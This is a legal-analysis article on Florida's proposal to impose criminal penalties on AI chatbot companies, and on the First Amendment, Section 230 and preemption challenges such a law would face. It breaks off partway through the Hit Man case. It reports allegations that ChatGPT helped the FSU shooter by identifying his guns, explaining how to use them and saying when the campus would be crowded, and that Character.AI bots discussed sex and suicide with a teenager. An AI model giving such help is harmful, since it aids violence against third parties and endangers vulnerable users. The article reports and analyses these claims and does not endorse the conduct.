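# Florida's plan for criminal penalties on AI chatbot companies: free speech, Section 230 and federal preemption

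## The proposal and the three federal challenges it faces

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants companies behind AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to face criminal penalties when a chatbot plays a part in a crime. He announced the plan in Tampa on 8 September 2026 and said he would take it to the state legislature. If legislators pass it, the law will face three main federal challenges. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and a chatbot's output consists largely of words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, shields online services from liability for material that other people supply. And both the White House and members of Congress have been trying to override state laws on AI. The outcome of each challenge depends heavily on the wording of the law, which has not yet been written.

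### What Uthmeier announced

The plan would make any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product liable if the product participates in a crime, CBS News reported in *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. It would target companies with "practical control" over design, training, deployment and safety settings. If practical control is required for guilt, the law would reach OpenAI and its rivals, and perhaps a business that adapts a licensed model for its own customers. If it is only one example of control, distributing a product would be enough for liability, and an app store that offers ChatGPT for download could be prosecuted. The Capitolist, in *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), described companies with practical control as included among the owners, controllers and distributors. That favours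 the wider reading, but a reporter's summary is weak evidence of how the law will be drafted.

Uthmeier conceded that the state "can't lock up a company behind bars", as WLRN reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. He has in mind heavy fines, restitution (payments to victims), court-ordered monitoring of the company and suspension of its business in Florida. Suspension, which WLRN reported only as a possibility, would probably hurt a large chatbot company most, because it would cut off every lawful user in the state as well as the criminals.

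It is also unclear what a chatbot would have to do to trigger the penalties. Uthmeier spoke of chatbots that "break the law". CBS News and The Capitolist wrote of participation in crimes, while WFTV, in *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*, reported sanctions for chatbots that "facilitate or commit" them. Facilitation is broader than participation, since a locksmith's manual can facilitate a burglary without being a participant in it.

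The largest gap is the mental state, or *mens rea*, that the law would require, meaning what a defendant must have known, intended or disregarded to be guilty. According to The Capitolist, Uthmeier's office released no full text and did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. WLRN reported that nobody had drafted the bill yet. Uthmeier's remarks leave the requirement unclear. He argued that when a product takes part in a crime, "the company that built it is not a bystander", which does not depend on what anyone at the company knew. But he also said his office was looking into what executives had intended and how aware they had been. That remark concerned his office's inquiries, so it is weak evidence about the bill.

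Uthmeier also wants Florida's Board of Medicine to examine chatbots that give medical advice. That is a separate plan, with different legal problems.

### The killings and the criminal investigation

The proposal follows a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025 that killed two people. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder, and that they intend to seek the death penalty. Schneider, WLRN and The Capitolist report six wounded, while CBS News reports five. The Florida Attorney General's Office mentioned only "several others" in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

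Investigators say Ikner used ChatGPT while planning the attack. According to The Capitolist and WLRN, he asked about firearms and ammunition, when and where the campus would be crowded, and the punishment and publicity that follow such shootings.

Uthmeier announced an inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026 and turned it into a criminal investigation on 21 April. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in a release from the Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). His theory is complicity, or aiding and abetting, which means criminal liability for helping or encouraging a crime that someone else commits. Florida's complicity statute treats this as seriously as committing the crime. Uthmeier accepts that nobody can charge a chatbot, so the hard part of his case is showing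 that the program's answers make the company guilty.

His prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm others or themselves, and on cooperation with the police. They also demanded leadership charts and lists of the employees who work on ChatGPT. Most of this would help to establish who at OpenAI knew of the danger and what they had decided to do about it. That evidence would matter far less if the chatbot's answers alone were enough to make the company guilty.

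Later in April the office extended the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida (USF). The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, possessing firearms and the risk of neighbours hearing a shot.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the FSU shooting. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual information widely available in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She said the company had volunteered information to law enforcement and was still cooperating.

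Uthmeier made two criticisms in September. He said that a chatbot should not supply such specific information and that, at the very least, Ikner's questions should have led to a warning to the police. The second criticism concerns OpenAI's failure to alert anyone else, rather than what ChatGPT told its user. A legislature that took it seriously might create a duty to report threats, which would be a different law from the one Uthmeier described.

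News coverage since then has reported no charges against OpenAI. Any charge over the FSU or USF cases would have to rest on the law in force at the time, not the proposed law, because the Constitution forbids states to punish people under a criminal law passed after the event.

### The civil suit and the calendar

Uthmeier has also sued OpenAI in civil court, where the state can win money and court orders but not a conviction. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June in the circuit court for Highlands County, naming five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The state is suing under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It brings ten counts and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land reported in *Florida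 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Most of this is consumer protection. Florida alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how safe and reliable ChatGPT is, especially for children. But the state's lawyers also wrote that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted" because of OpenAI's misrepresentations and its "careless introduction" of the product. They want to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". In these passages the state accuses the defendants of carelessness and disregard for a known danger, not of wanting anyone shot. That difference will matter when the legislature chooses which mental state the crime requires.

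OpenAI moved the suit to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In July, Florida asked the court to return the case to state court and called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). In September, the federal judge found no jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims and sent the case back (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

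On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists his demands. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT, and end its alleged misstatements about safety. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of the first person and to the way it prolongs conversations. The state's lawyers argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such restraints and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". No ruling on the motion has been reported. The motion is the latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's case timeline, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), which still lists the suit as "under deliberation".

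The timing of the criminal proposal depends on the legislature's schedule. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed Uthmeier as attorney general, and Uthmeier won election to the office on 3 November, as Soule (2026) reported in *Republican James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general's race*. He can therefore press the plan when the next regular session opens in March 2027. Legislators could take up a bill before then only in a special session, and press coverage since September has not mentioned a bill.

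### Three versions of an unwritten law

There is no text to assess, so it makes sense to consider what would happen to each of the main versions Florida might choose. The three sentences below are illustrations written for this analysis, and none comes from Uthmeier's office. In each, the defendant is a company with practical control over an AI system, so the main difference is the mental state required.

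In the *no-fault version*, a company is guilty whenever its chatbot takes part in a crime, whatever the company knew:

> Illustration: "A company that has practical control over an artificial intelligence system commits an offense if the system participates in a crime."

In the *recklessness version*, the company must have known of a serious risk that its chatbot would help crimes and must have disregarded it:

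> Illustration: "A company that has practical control over an artificial intelligence system commits an offense if the system participates in a crime and the company knew of, and consciously disregarded, a serious risk that the system would help people commit crimes."

In the *intent version*, the company must have meant to help the crime, as ordinary complicity law requires:

For illustration, a criminal statute could read: "A company that has practical control over an artificial intelligence system commits an offense if, intending that a crime be committed, it uses the system to help another person commit that crime."

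Suppose a shooting with the facts alleged at FSU took place after such a law came into force. Under the no-fault version, the trial would be about the chat logs, and OpenAI's internal files could not affect the outcome. Prosecutors would have to show that ChatGPT's answers amounted to participation, and OpenAI would reply, much as Waters did, that answering factual questions is not participation.

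Under the recklessness version, those files would be the central evidence. A company with a very large number of users can hardly deny knowing that some will ask for help with crimes, so the dispute would be over whether it "disregarded" that risk. That would depend on which safeguards it had, what its staff had warned about, and whether it released the product anyway. The subpoenas cover these subjects, and the state already makes similar accusations in its civil suit.

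The intent version would be hard to use in such a case, because prosecutors would need evidence that the company wanted the shooting to happen, and Uthmeier has not publicly offered any theory on which OpenAI did. It would still cover a firm that built a chatbot for fraudsters, for example, and it would add penalties designed for corporations. But it would change little for the cases that prompted the proposal, so a legislature that wants to reach companies like OpenAI has a reason to choose one of the other two versions.

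### How federal law can defeat a state crime

States write most American criminal law and can create new offences without federal permission. But the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution and valid federal statutes superior to state law, and state judges must apply that rule just as federal judges do. A state criminal law can therefore be invalid because it violates a constitutional right or because a federal statute displaces it.

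The first challenge is based on the constitutional right to free speech. The text of the First Amendment restrains only Congress, but for about a century the Supreme Court has applied its protection of speech to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. If Florida punishes speech that the First Amendment protects, a court must refuse to uphold the conviction, whether or not Congress has ever legislated on the subject. Congress could not make the law valid by approving it.

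A federal statute can displace state law, which is called *preemption*. Whether it does depends on what Congress has done. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not impose certain kinds of rule or liability, and courts decide how far those words reach. In field preemption, Congress has included no such words but has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for the states. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

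In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied the last two kinds of preemption to state crimes. Arizona had made it a state offence for an immigrant to break the federal registration rules. The Court struck that offence down because Congress had occupied the whole field of registration, which ruled out even a state law that copied the federal one. Arizona had also made it a crime for unauthorised immigrants to seek work. The Court held that this offence was an obstacle to Congress's deliberate choice to impose criminal penalties on employers but not on workers.

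The Section 230 challenge is an express preemption challenge, because the statute itself bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. The dispute is over whether its immunity covers a chatbot's answers. Section 230 protects a service against liability for content from another *information content provider*, the statute's term for whoever is responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing online content. If OpenAI is itself a creator of what ChatGPT writes, the immunity may not protect it. Whether the immunity applies does not appear to depend on which of the three versions of the Florida law is at issue. Changing the mental state the law requires matters more under the First Amendment, where judges often consider what a speaker knew or meant.

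Federal efforts to override state AI laws differ from the other two challenges because much of what they would do is not yet law. The White House has a framework that asks Congress to displace state AI laws, and members of Congress have bills, but neither preempts anything unless Congress enacts it. Even without a federal statute, courts can strike down a state law under the *dormant Commerce Clause*, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. Florida's lawyers should expect that argument too, because the state would be regulating products that companies build elsewhere and offer nationwide.

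Mealey's reported that the judge in the civil suit found in September that "complete preemption" did not apply. This doctrine, which is easily confused with ordinary preemption, determines which court hears a case. A few federal statutes cover a subject so fully that a claim under state law counts as a federal claim from the start, and the defendant may move it to federal court. Ordinary preemption is a defence, and a federal defence is not enough to move a case. The ruling therefore left OpenAI unable to choose federal court, but it can still argue in state court that federal law defeats the claim.

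### Two routes into court

A company can sue in federal court before anyone enforces the law, alone or through a trade association, and ask for an injunction against prosecutions. Florida itself is largely immune from such suits, but since *Ex parte Young* in 1908 the Supreme Court has let challengers sue the officials who would enforce an unconstitutional law. The defendant here would be Uthmeier, perhaps along with the state's local prosecutors. The challenger must show a credible threat that these officials will use the law against it, which OpenAI would have little trouble doing after the events of 2026.

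When a company sues early, there is not yet a crime, a chat log or a particular defendant for the court to consider. The company will usually bring a *facial challenge*, a suit asking a court to strike down a whole law, not only its use against one defendant. These challenges are hard to win because a law that is invalid in some cases may be valid in others. A chatbot law could cover anything from answers to factual questions to a program that writes and sends fraudulent emails by itself.

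The other route is to wait for charges and raise federal law as a defence. The company would ask the Florida trial court to dismiss the case and, if it lost, would appeal through the state courts and then to the US Supreme Court, which would be unlikely to hear the case. The dispute would concern specific conversations, and the company would need to show only that Florida could not punish the conduct charged. But it would risk conviction, and the sentence could include suspension from the state. Many companies would restrict their chatbots rather than take that risk.

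A company that wants a federal judge to decide first has to sue before Florida charges it. Under *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision, federal courts generally refuse to interfere with a state prosecution that has already begun, and defendants can seldom move one to federal court. The Florida constitution gives companies some time to sue, because a new act takes effect on the sixtieth day after the legislative session ends unless legislators choose another date.

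## Whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech

However a company gets into court, its First Amendment case depends first on whether a chatbot's answers are speech. If they are not, Florida can regulate them roughly as it regulates car brakes. If they are, the state must show either that the answers belong to a kind of speech it may punish or that its law passes a demanding constitutional test. The question is the same for all three versions of the law, whichever mental state Florida chooses, because whether an answer about ammunition is speech does not depend on what anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

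### The argument for protection

The companies' argument has three premises:

1. Text that conveys information is speech.
2. A company expresses itself when it trains a model and instructs it how to answer.
3. Even if the model has no rights, its users have a right to receive information.

A company must establish the premise about text, but it can then win on either its own right to speak or its users' right to read, even if it loses on the other.

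The Supreme Court reads "speech" broadly. In 2011, it held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* that video games qualify, and it repeated in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that creating and spreading information is speech. Clay Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (AEI, 2025) relies on *Brown* to argue that chatbot output is speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also classes the output as speech and not conduct, partly because he thinks it would be worse to let the government decide which answers a chatbot may give.

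Opponents reply that words are not speech unless somebody uses them to communicate. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a court brief that a language model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose, because the model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data. Anika Collier Navaroli draws on the same idea in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026), citing a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as stitching words together without reference to meaning. The clinic also drew an analogy with copyright, which in the United States requires a human author. That analogy seems weak, because copyright does not cover facts either, and nobody concludes from this that a state may forbid people to publish them.

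The point about intent is more serious, but it concerns how a chatbot produces text, while Florida objects to what readers learn from it. A state that punishes a company because a user learned something from an answer is regulating the answer for its content, which is the usual reason for applying the First Amendment.

Developers pick a chatbot's training data, reward some kinds of answer over others and write standing instructions on tone and on what to refuse. EFF, a digital-rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology have argued in a brief that output can therefore reflect the expressive choices of a chatbot's creators. But those choices are general, and a Florida prosecution would usually concern a specific answer that nobody at the company had anticipated. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the FSU shooting, alleges in a suit filed in May 2026 that ChatGPT told Phoenix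 Ikner his Glock had no safety and was "quick to use under stress" (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Nobody at OpenAI wrote that answer, and the company would hardly call it its message. OpenAI's own expression is easiest to see in its rules, such as the rule that ChatGPT should refuse to help build a bomb. Claiming authorship too firmly could also weaken OpenAI's case for Section 230 immunity.

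The claim about users has older support. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee requested it in writing. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not need to find that foreign governments had any. Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, extended this principle by arguing that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

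But the Court also wrote, in a 1976 case about advertisements for prescription drugs, that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". *Lamont* shows that a reader's right does not depend on the speaker having constitutional rights, but because humans wrote the propaganda in that case, it does not show that the right survives when there is no speaker.

### Speakers, listeners and products

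People often merge the company's right to speak with the user's right to read, but the difference matters a great deal for Florida. If only the company's right counted, the state could say that punishing answers the company never meant to give doesn't interfere with anything the company wanted to express. That argument fails against a user, because someone who asks how a rifle works, for a novel or a hunting trip, loses the answer if OpenAI stops giving it for fear of prosecution, regardless of who composed it.

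Many plaintiffs' lawyers start from a third idea, that a chatbot is a product whose defects the state may regulate. Its output may still be speech, because a thing can be a product in one respect and speech in another. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court in California refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers relied on it to pick mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges said charts were different because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both an encyclopedia and a technical tool, so a court that calls it a product still has to ask which part of it the state wants to punish.

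### *Moody v. NetChoice* and decisions left to AI

Florida has already faced technology companies in a speech case before the Supreme Court. In 2021 it passed a law that restricted how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label posts and barred them from banning candidates for office. The trade association NetChoice sued, and the case reached the Court together with a challenge to a similar Texas law.

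In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. She compared it to a newspaper editor choosing what to print. A state may not interfere with those choices just to get the balance of views it prefers. The Court did not decide whether the Florida and Texas laws at issue were valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not done the analysis a facial challenge requires. Three justices who agreed with that result called the discussion of curation non-binding, but lower courts are unlikely to ignore it.

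Kagan did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, with no content standards behind them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, reasoned in a separate opinion that if a platform builds an algorithm to remove posts that support some position, the algorithm carries out a human choice to exclude a message. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, asking it to remove hateful content and leaving a language model to determine what is hateful.

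Calvert objects that Barrett was discussing systems that feed users third-party content, and that her doubts don't fit a chatbot well because it composes its own. This difference could help either side, since writing is ordinarily more expressive than selecting what others have written, but only because a person does the writing. A better reason not to rely too much on Barrett's remarks is that they concern the platform's right as a speaker. She did not suggest that readers lose any rights when a machine chooses what to show them.

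### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Orlando was the first to consider Barrett's question for a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mainly ones imitating *Game of Thrones* characters. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which she issued on 21 May, denied most of what they asked for.

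Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, though she noted that a chatbot itself is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had let challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young male customers, and to a lecturer who invoked the rights of unmarried people to contest his conviction for supplying contraceptives. The lecturer's case is the closer precedent for Florida's plan because he was a criminal defendant, and OpenAI could rely on the same rule if Florida charged it.

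But users can have a free-speech right to the output only if it is speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". The defendants had likened Character.AI to video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them. She wrote that they had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She thought the output looked more like Barrett's example of decisions left to AI than like an algorithm carrying out a human choice.

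Garcia's side has claimed more than Conway decided. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit, listed as one takeaway that the outputs "are not protected speech". But Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and hears no evidence. She declined to decide the question in the company's favour, but left it open.

Conway allowed Garcia's product claims so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters told her son about sex and suicide, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the alleged design defects. That test is generous to plaintiffs, and a prosecutor could use it to turn almost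 any objection to an answer into an objection to design, since a better filter would have stopped the answer.

Most of the case went forward, including claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Google had to defend itself as an alleged component supplier and as an alleged aider and abettor. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

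The company then sought permission for an early appeal, since a defendant has no automatic right to one when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, backed the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that Conway had presumed the output to be non-expressive and had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. She denied permission in July 2025. Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. They disclosed little about the terms apart from a commitment to new safety features for users under 18. No appeals court therefore reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges.

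Conway's reasoning is thin, and the defendants are partly to blame. Eric Goldman, a law professor, observed on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that they had invoked their users' rights without claiming to be publishers themselves, which left their own First Amendment role unclear. But Conway's reasoning also has a gap, because she agreed to consider listeners' rights and then used Barrett's question about a speaker's choices to decide whether there was any speech for them to hear. Jane Bambauer, another law professor, tested the result against a hypothetical law forbidding ChatGPT to criticise Governor DeSantis, in a post that Libertarian Guide republished as *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. If chatbot output is not speech, it is hard to explain what would be wrong with that law.

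Precedent from the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above Conway, also favours the companies. That court would hear an appeal in any federal challenge to Florida's law, and it has twice insisted that "speech is speech" when governments in the state tried to regulate talk as something else. It struck down parts of a Florida law that stopped doctors asking patients about guns, and it blocked local bans on talk therapy intended to change minors' sexual orientation. Conway could distinguish those cases because the speakers were people, but they still suggest that the court does not easily accept attempts to classify words as something other than speech.

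### Rulings and motions since *Garcia*

Columbia Journalism Review reported in July 2026 that courts had not yet given definitive guidance on chatbot output. The next month, a federal judge in California ruled for the state on a related question, again refusing to block a law that bars social media companies from using algorithmic feeds for children without their parents' consent. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms which show users "interesting" content are not protected speech. Kagan had set aside this kind of feed, and Barrett had doubted that it was protected. Florida could argue that a chatbot, too, merely predicts what will satisfy its user. But the California law restricts how posts are delivered, and children can still find the same posts by searching, whereas a company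 that stops answering a question for fear of prosecution withholds the information itself.

The FSU suits may produce a more direct answer. In October, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. A judge could avoid the constitutional issue in these cases by finding that OpenAI owed the victims no legal duty, or that ChatGPT did not cause their deaths. A judge hearing an early challenge to a new criminal law could not avoid the issue so easily.

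### The scholars' disagreement

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson make the leading case for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that AI programs have no rights of their own. A program's creators may have a claim based on the choices that shaped its output, but the paper relies more on users' rights to listen and to speak. The right to speak matters because many people use chatbots to draft what they publish. A state that limits what a chatbot may write for them limits their own writing, much as a restriction on cameras would limit what photographers can show.

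Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the AI has no rights, and its answers are no more its creators' expression than a child's remarks are a parent's, because they built it to be able to produce almost any idea, including ideas they have never considered or would reject. He argues that the answers aren't the user's speech either, just as a friend's reply isn't the speech of the person who asked the question. Salib contrasts chatbots with video games, whose designers have particular things to convey.

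Salib accepts that chatbots have some First Amendment protection because they help people speak and listen, though he thinks the amendment limits regulation of such activities less strictly than regulation of speech itself. This gives him an answer to Bambauer's example of a ban on criticising the governor. A court could strike down the ban as an attempt to keep citizens from a political view, without treating ChatGPT's words as anyone's speech. Courts would be more sympathetic to a law meant to prevent killings.

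The practical disagreement is about how closely a court should scrutinize a safety law, which depends on whether a reader's right to receive information requires a human speaker. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson have the stronger argument about a law like Florida's, because the state would be punishing a company for what its users learned, and lawful users would lose the same information. Salib's account is stronger against the company's claim to be expressing itself. A cautious judge could also assume, without deciding, that the answers are speech and move on to whether Florida may punish the company for them anyway.

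### Three examples

The first case is a chatbot that quotes an encyclopedia entry on a rifle. A person wrote the entry, so it has a speaker under any theory, and the user has a right to read it. Even Salib's argument gives Florida little help here, because he denies protection on the ground that nobody is communicating. The company's own speech claim is less certain, though that hardly matters as long as it can assert its users' rights. If staff chose the encyclopedia as a source, that looks like the curation in *Moody*, but if the model selected the passage unaided, Barrett's doubts apply.

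OpenAI defends ChatGPT's FSU answers by saying they contained facts widely available from public sources, which makes them sound like this example. The match is imperfect because, according to Joshi's complaint, Ikner uploaded photographs of his guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. The facts may all have been public, but a reference book can't respond to a photograph of the reader's own gun.

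The theories disagree about advice that the chatbot composes itself, as when a user describes a campus and asks when it will be busiest, and the model works out an answer that no person has written down. Under Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's approach, the user is receiving information, and it doesn't matter that the answer has no author. Salib would say that no one has spoken, and that Florida is regulating a tool that helps people find things out. Conway's order is closer to his view but doesn't adopt his conclusion. Product lawyers would compare the answer to the aeronautical chart in *Winter*, which a user consults in order to act. The speech question matters most for this kind of answer, because most of the conversations that worry Uthmeier involve it. Protection would not necessarily shield the company from punishment, since some speech that helps a crime can be punished.

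An order placed by an AI agent is a different case. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy ammunition that he may not lawfully own, and the agent fills in the shop's form and pays. The form consists of words, but the state is regulating a purchase, and neither side of the academic debate needs to treat buying ammunition as expression. It is harder to decide who made the purchase. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. The challenge is to work out which person, as Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (2026). That ruling interprets a different statute and does not bind Florida's courts, but they would face the same choice between the user and the company.

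Florida could avoid much of the First Amendment dispute by limiting its criminal penalties to actions an AI system takes, such as making purchases, transferring money or breaking into computers. Such a law would not cover the FSU shooting, because the state alleges only that ChatGPT answered questions.

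## When information that helps a crime loses protection

Florida wants its law to cover answers as well as actions. Even if a court rules or assumes that the answers are speech, the companies could still lose, because the First Amendment has exceptions. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that these exceptions apply to AI output much as they apply to human writing. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, agrees that a state may punish a chatbot's output when its content falls outside the amendment's protection. Florida's law must therefore either pass the demanding test for restrictions on protected speech or rely on an exception that covers a factual answer to someone who then commits a crime.

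The state's lawyers could argue that a chatbot's output is unprotected as incitement, solicitation, speech integral to criminal conduct, or aiding and abetting by words. These categories overlap, and judges do not always distinguish them, but each requires the speaker to have done something different.

### Urging a crime, asking for one and helping with one

The modern rule on incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader, Clarence Brandenburg, over a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The First Amendment therefore protects someone who argues that violence will one day be justified, even if a listener later acts on the argument.

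This test is about advocacy, and an explanation of how a gun works does not advocate shooting anyone. OpenAI says ChatGPT encouraged nothing illegal, and most of the questions the authorities have made public were factual. If incitement were the only exception, Florida would almost certainly lose.

Solicitation means intentionally asking or encouraging someone to commit a particular crime. The crime need not be imminent, so a man who offers money for a killing next year is already guilty of solicitation. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on offering or requesting child pornography because offers to take part in illegal transactions have no First Amendment protection. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a proposal to commit a crime from an abstract argument that the act should be legal.

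*United States v. Hansen* (2023) matters more for Florida. Helaman Hansen cheated hundreds of noncitizens by falsely telling them they could become US citizens if an American adopted them as adults. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against "encouraging or inducing" people to stay in the country unlawfully. Those words, read literally, might cover a relative who tells an immigrant she would be happier staying. The Court instead gave them their narrower criminal-law meaning, which covers only people who intentionally solicit or facilitate particular unlawful acts. It upheld the law on that reading, reasoning that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no protection.

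A Florida court might uphold a loosely worded chatbot law in the same way, by reading an intent requirement into it. But that would make the no-fault version similar to the intent version.

The third exception comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). Unionised ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to their non-union competitors, an arrangement that would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade. The Court upheld an order against the picketing because a state may forbid a course of conduct even when people carry it out partly through language. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog that Volokh founded, reports that the Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005 and has since used it to justify bans on soliciting crime and on distributing child pornography.

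The picketers in *Giboney* were trying to bring about something that was illegal apart from their speech. If the case were read without that limit, a state could make any speech a crime and then call it integral to that crime. Florida can point to murder as the separate crime, but it would still have to show that ChatGPT's answers were part of the murders and not just information the killer had.

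Aiding and abetting fits the FSU allegations best, because the helper need not propose the crime or argue for it. Someone who tells a burglar when the owners will be away has helped with the burglary, even if it was entirely the burglar's idea. Uthmeier was relying on this rule when he said ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. He noted that in Florida the rule also covers anyone who "counsels" a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

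His comparison leaves out the helper's mental state. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a defendant can become a principal by saying "some word" that helps, but only with "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". Just Security, a law and policy website, writes that the usual American rule also requires the helper to act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and that mere knowledge is not enough. A gun-shop clerk who answered Ikner's questions would be guilty of murder only if the clerk meant to help Ikner kill.

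Since these exceptions have different requirements, a prosecutor can sometimes avoid the strict incitement test by choosing another charge. Ronald Krotoszynski, a law professor, objects to this in an essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He wants courts to ask in every case about a speech crime whether the speech caused serious social harm or had an obvious potential to cause it. This test would do little to help OpenAI in a case about two deaths, but it could stop Florida from using a broad law against chatbots that help with shoplifting.

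### The *Hit Man* case

The best-known ruling on aiding and abetting by words concerns *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a book that Paladin Enterprises sold by mail order. On 3 March 1993, in Maryland, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Trevor's father, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry, hoping to obtain $2 million from the boy's injury settlement. Perry owned the book and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

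Paladin asked for a ruling that the First Amendment was a complete defence. For the purposes of that motion, it stipulated to facts that hardly any publisher would admit:

- Its marketing was meant to "attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals".
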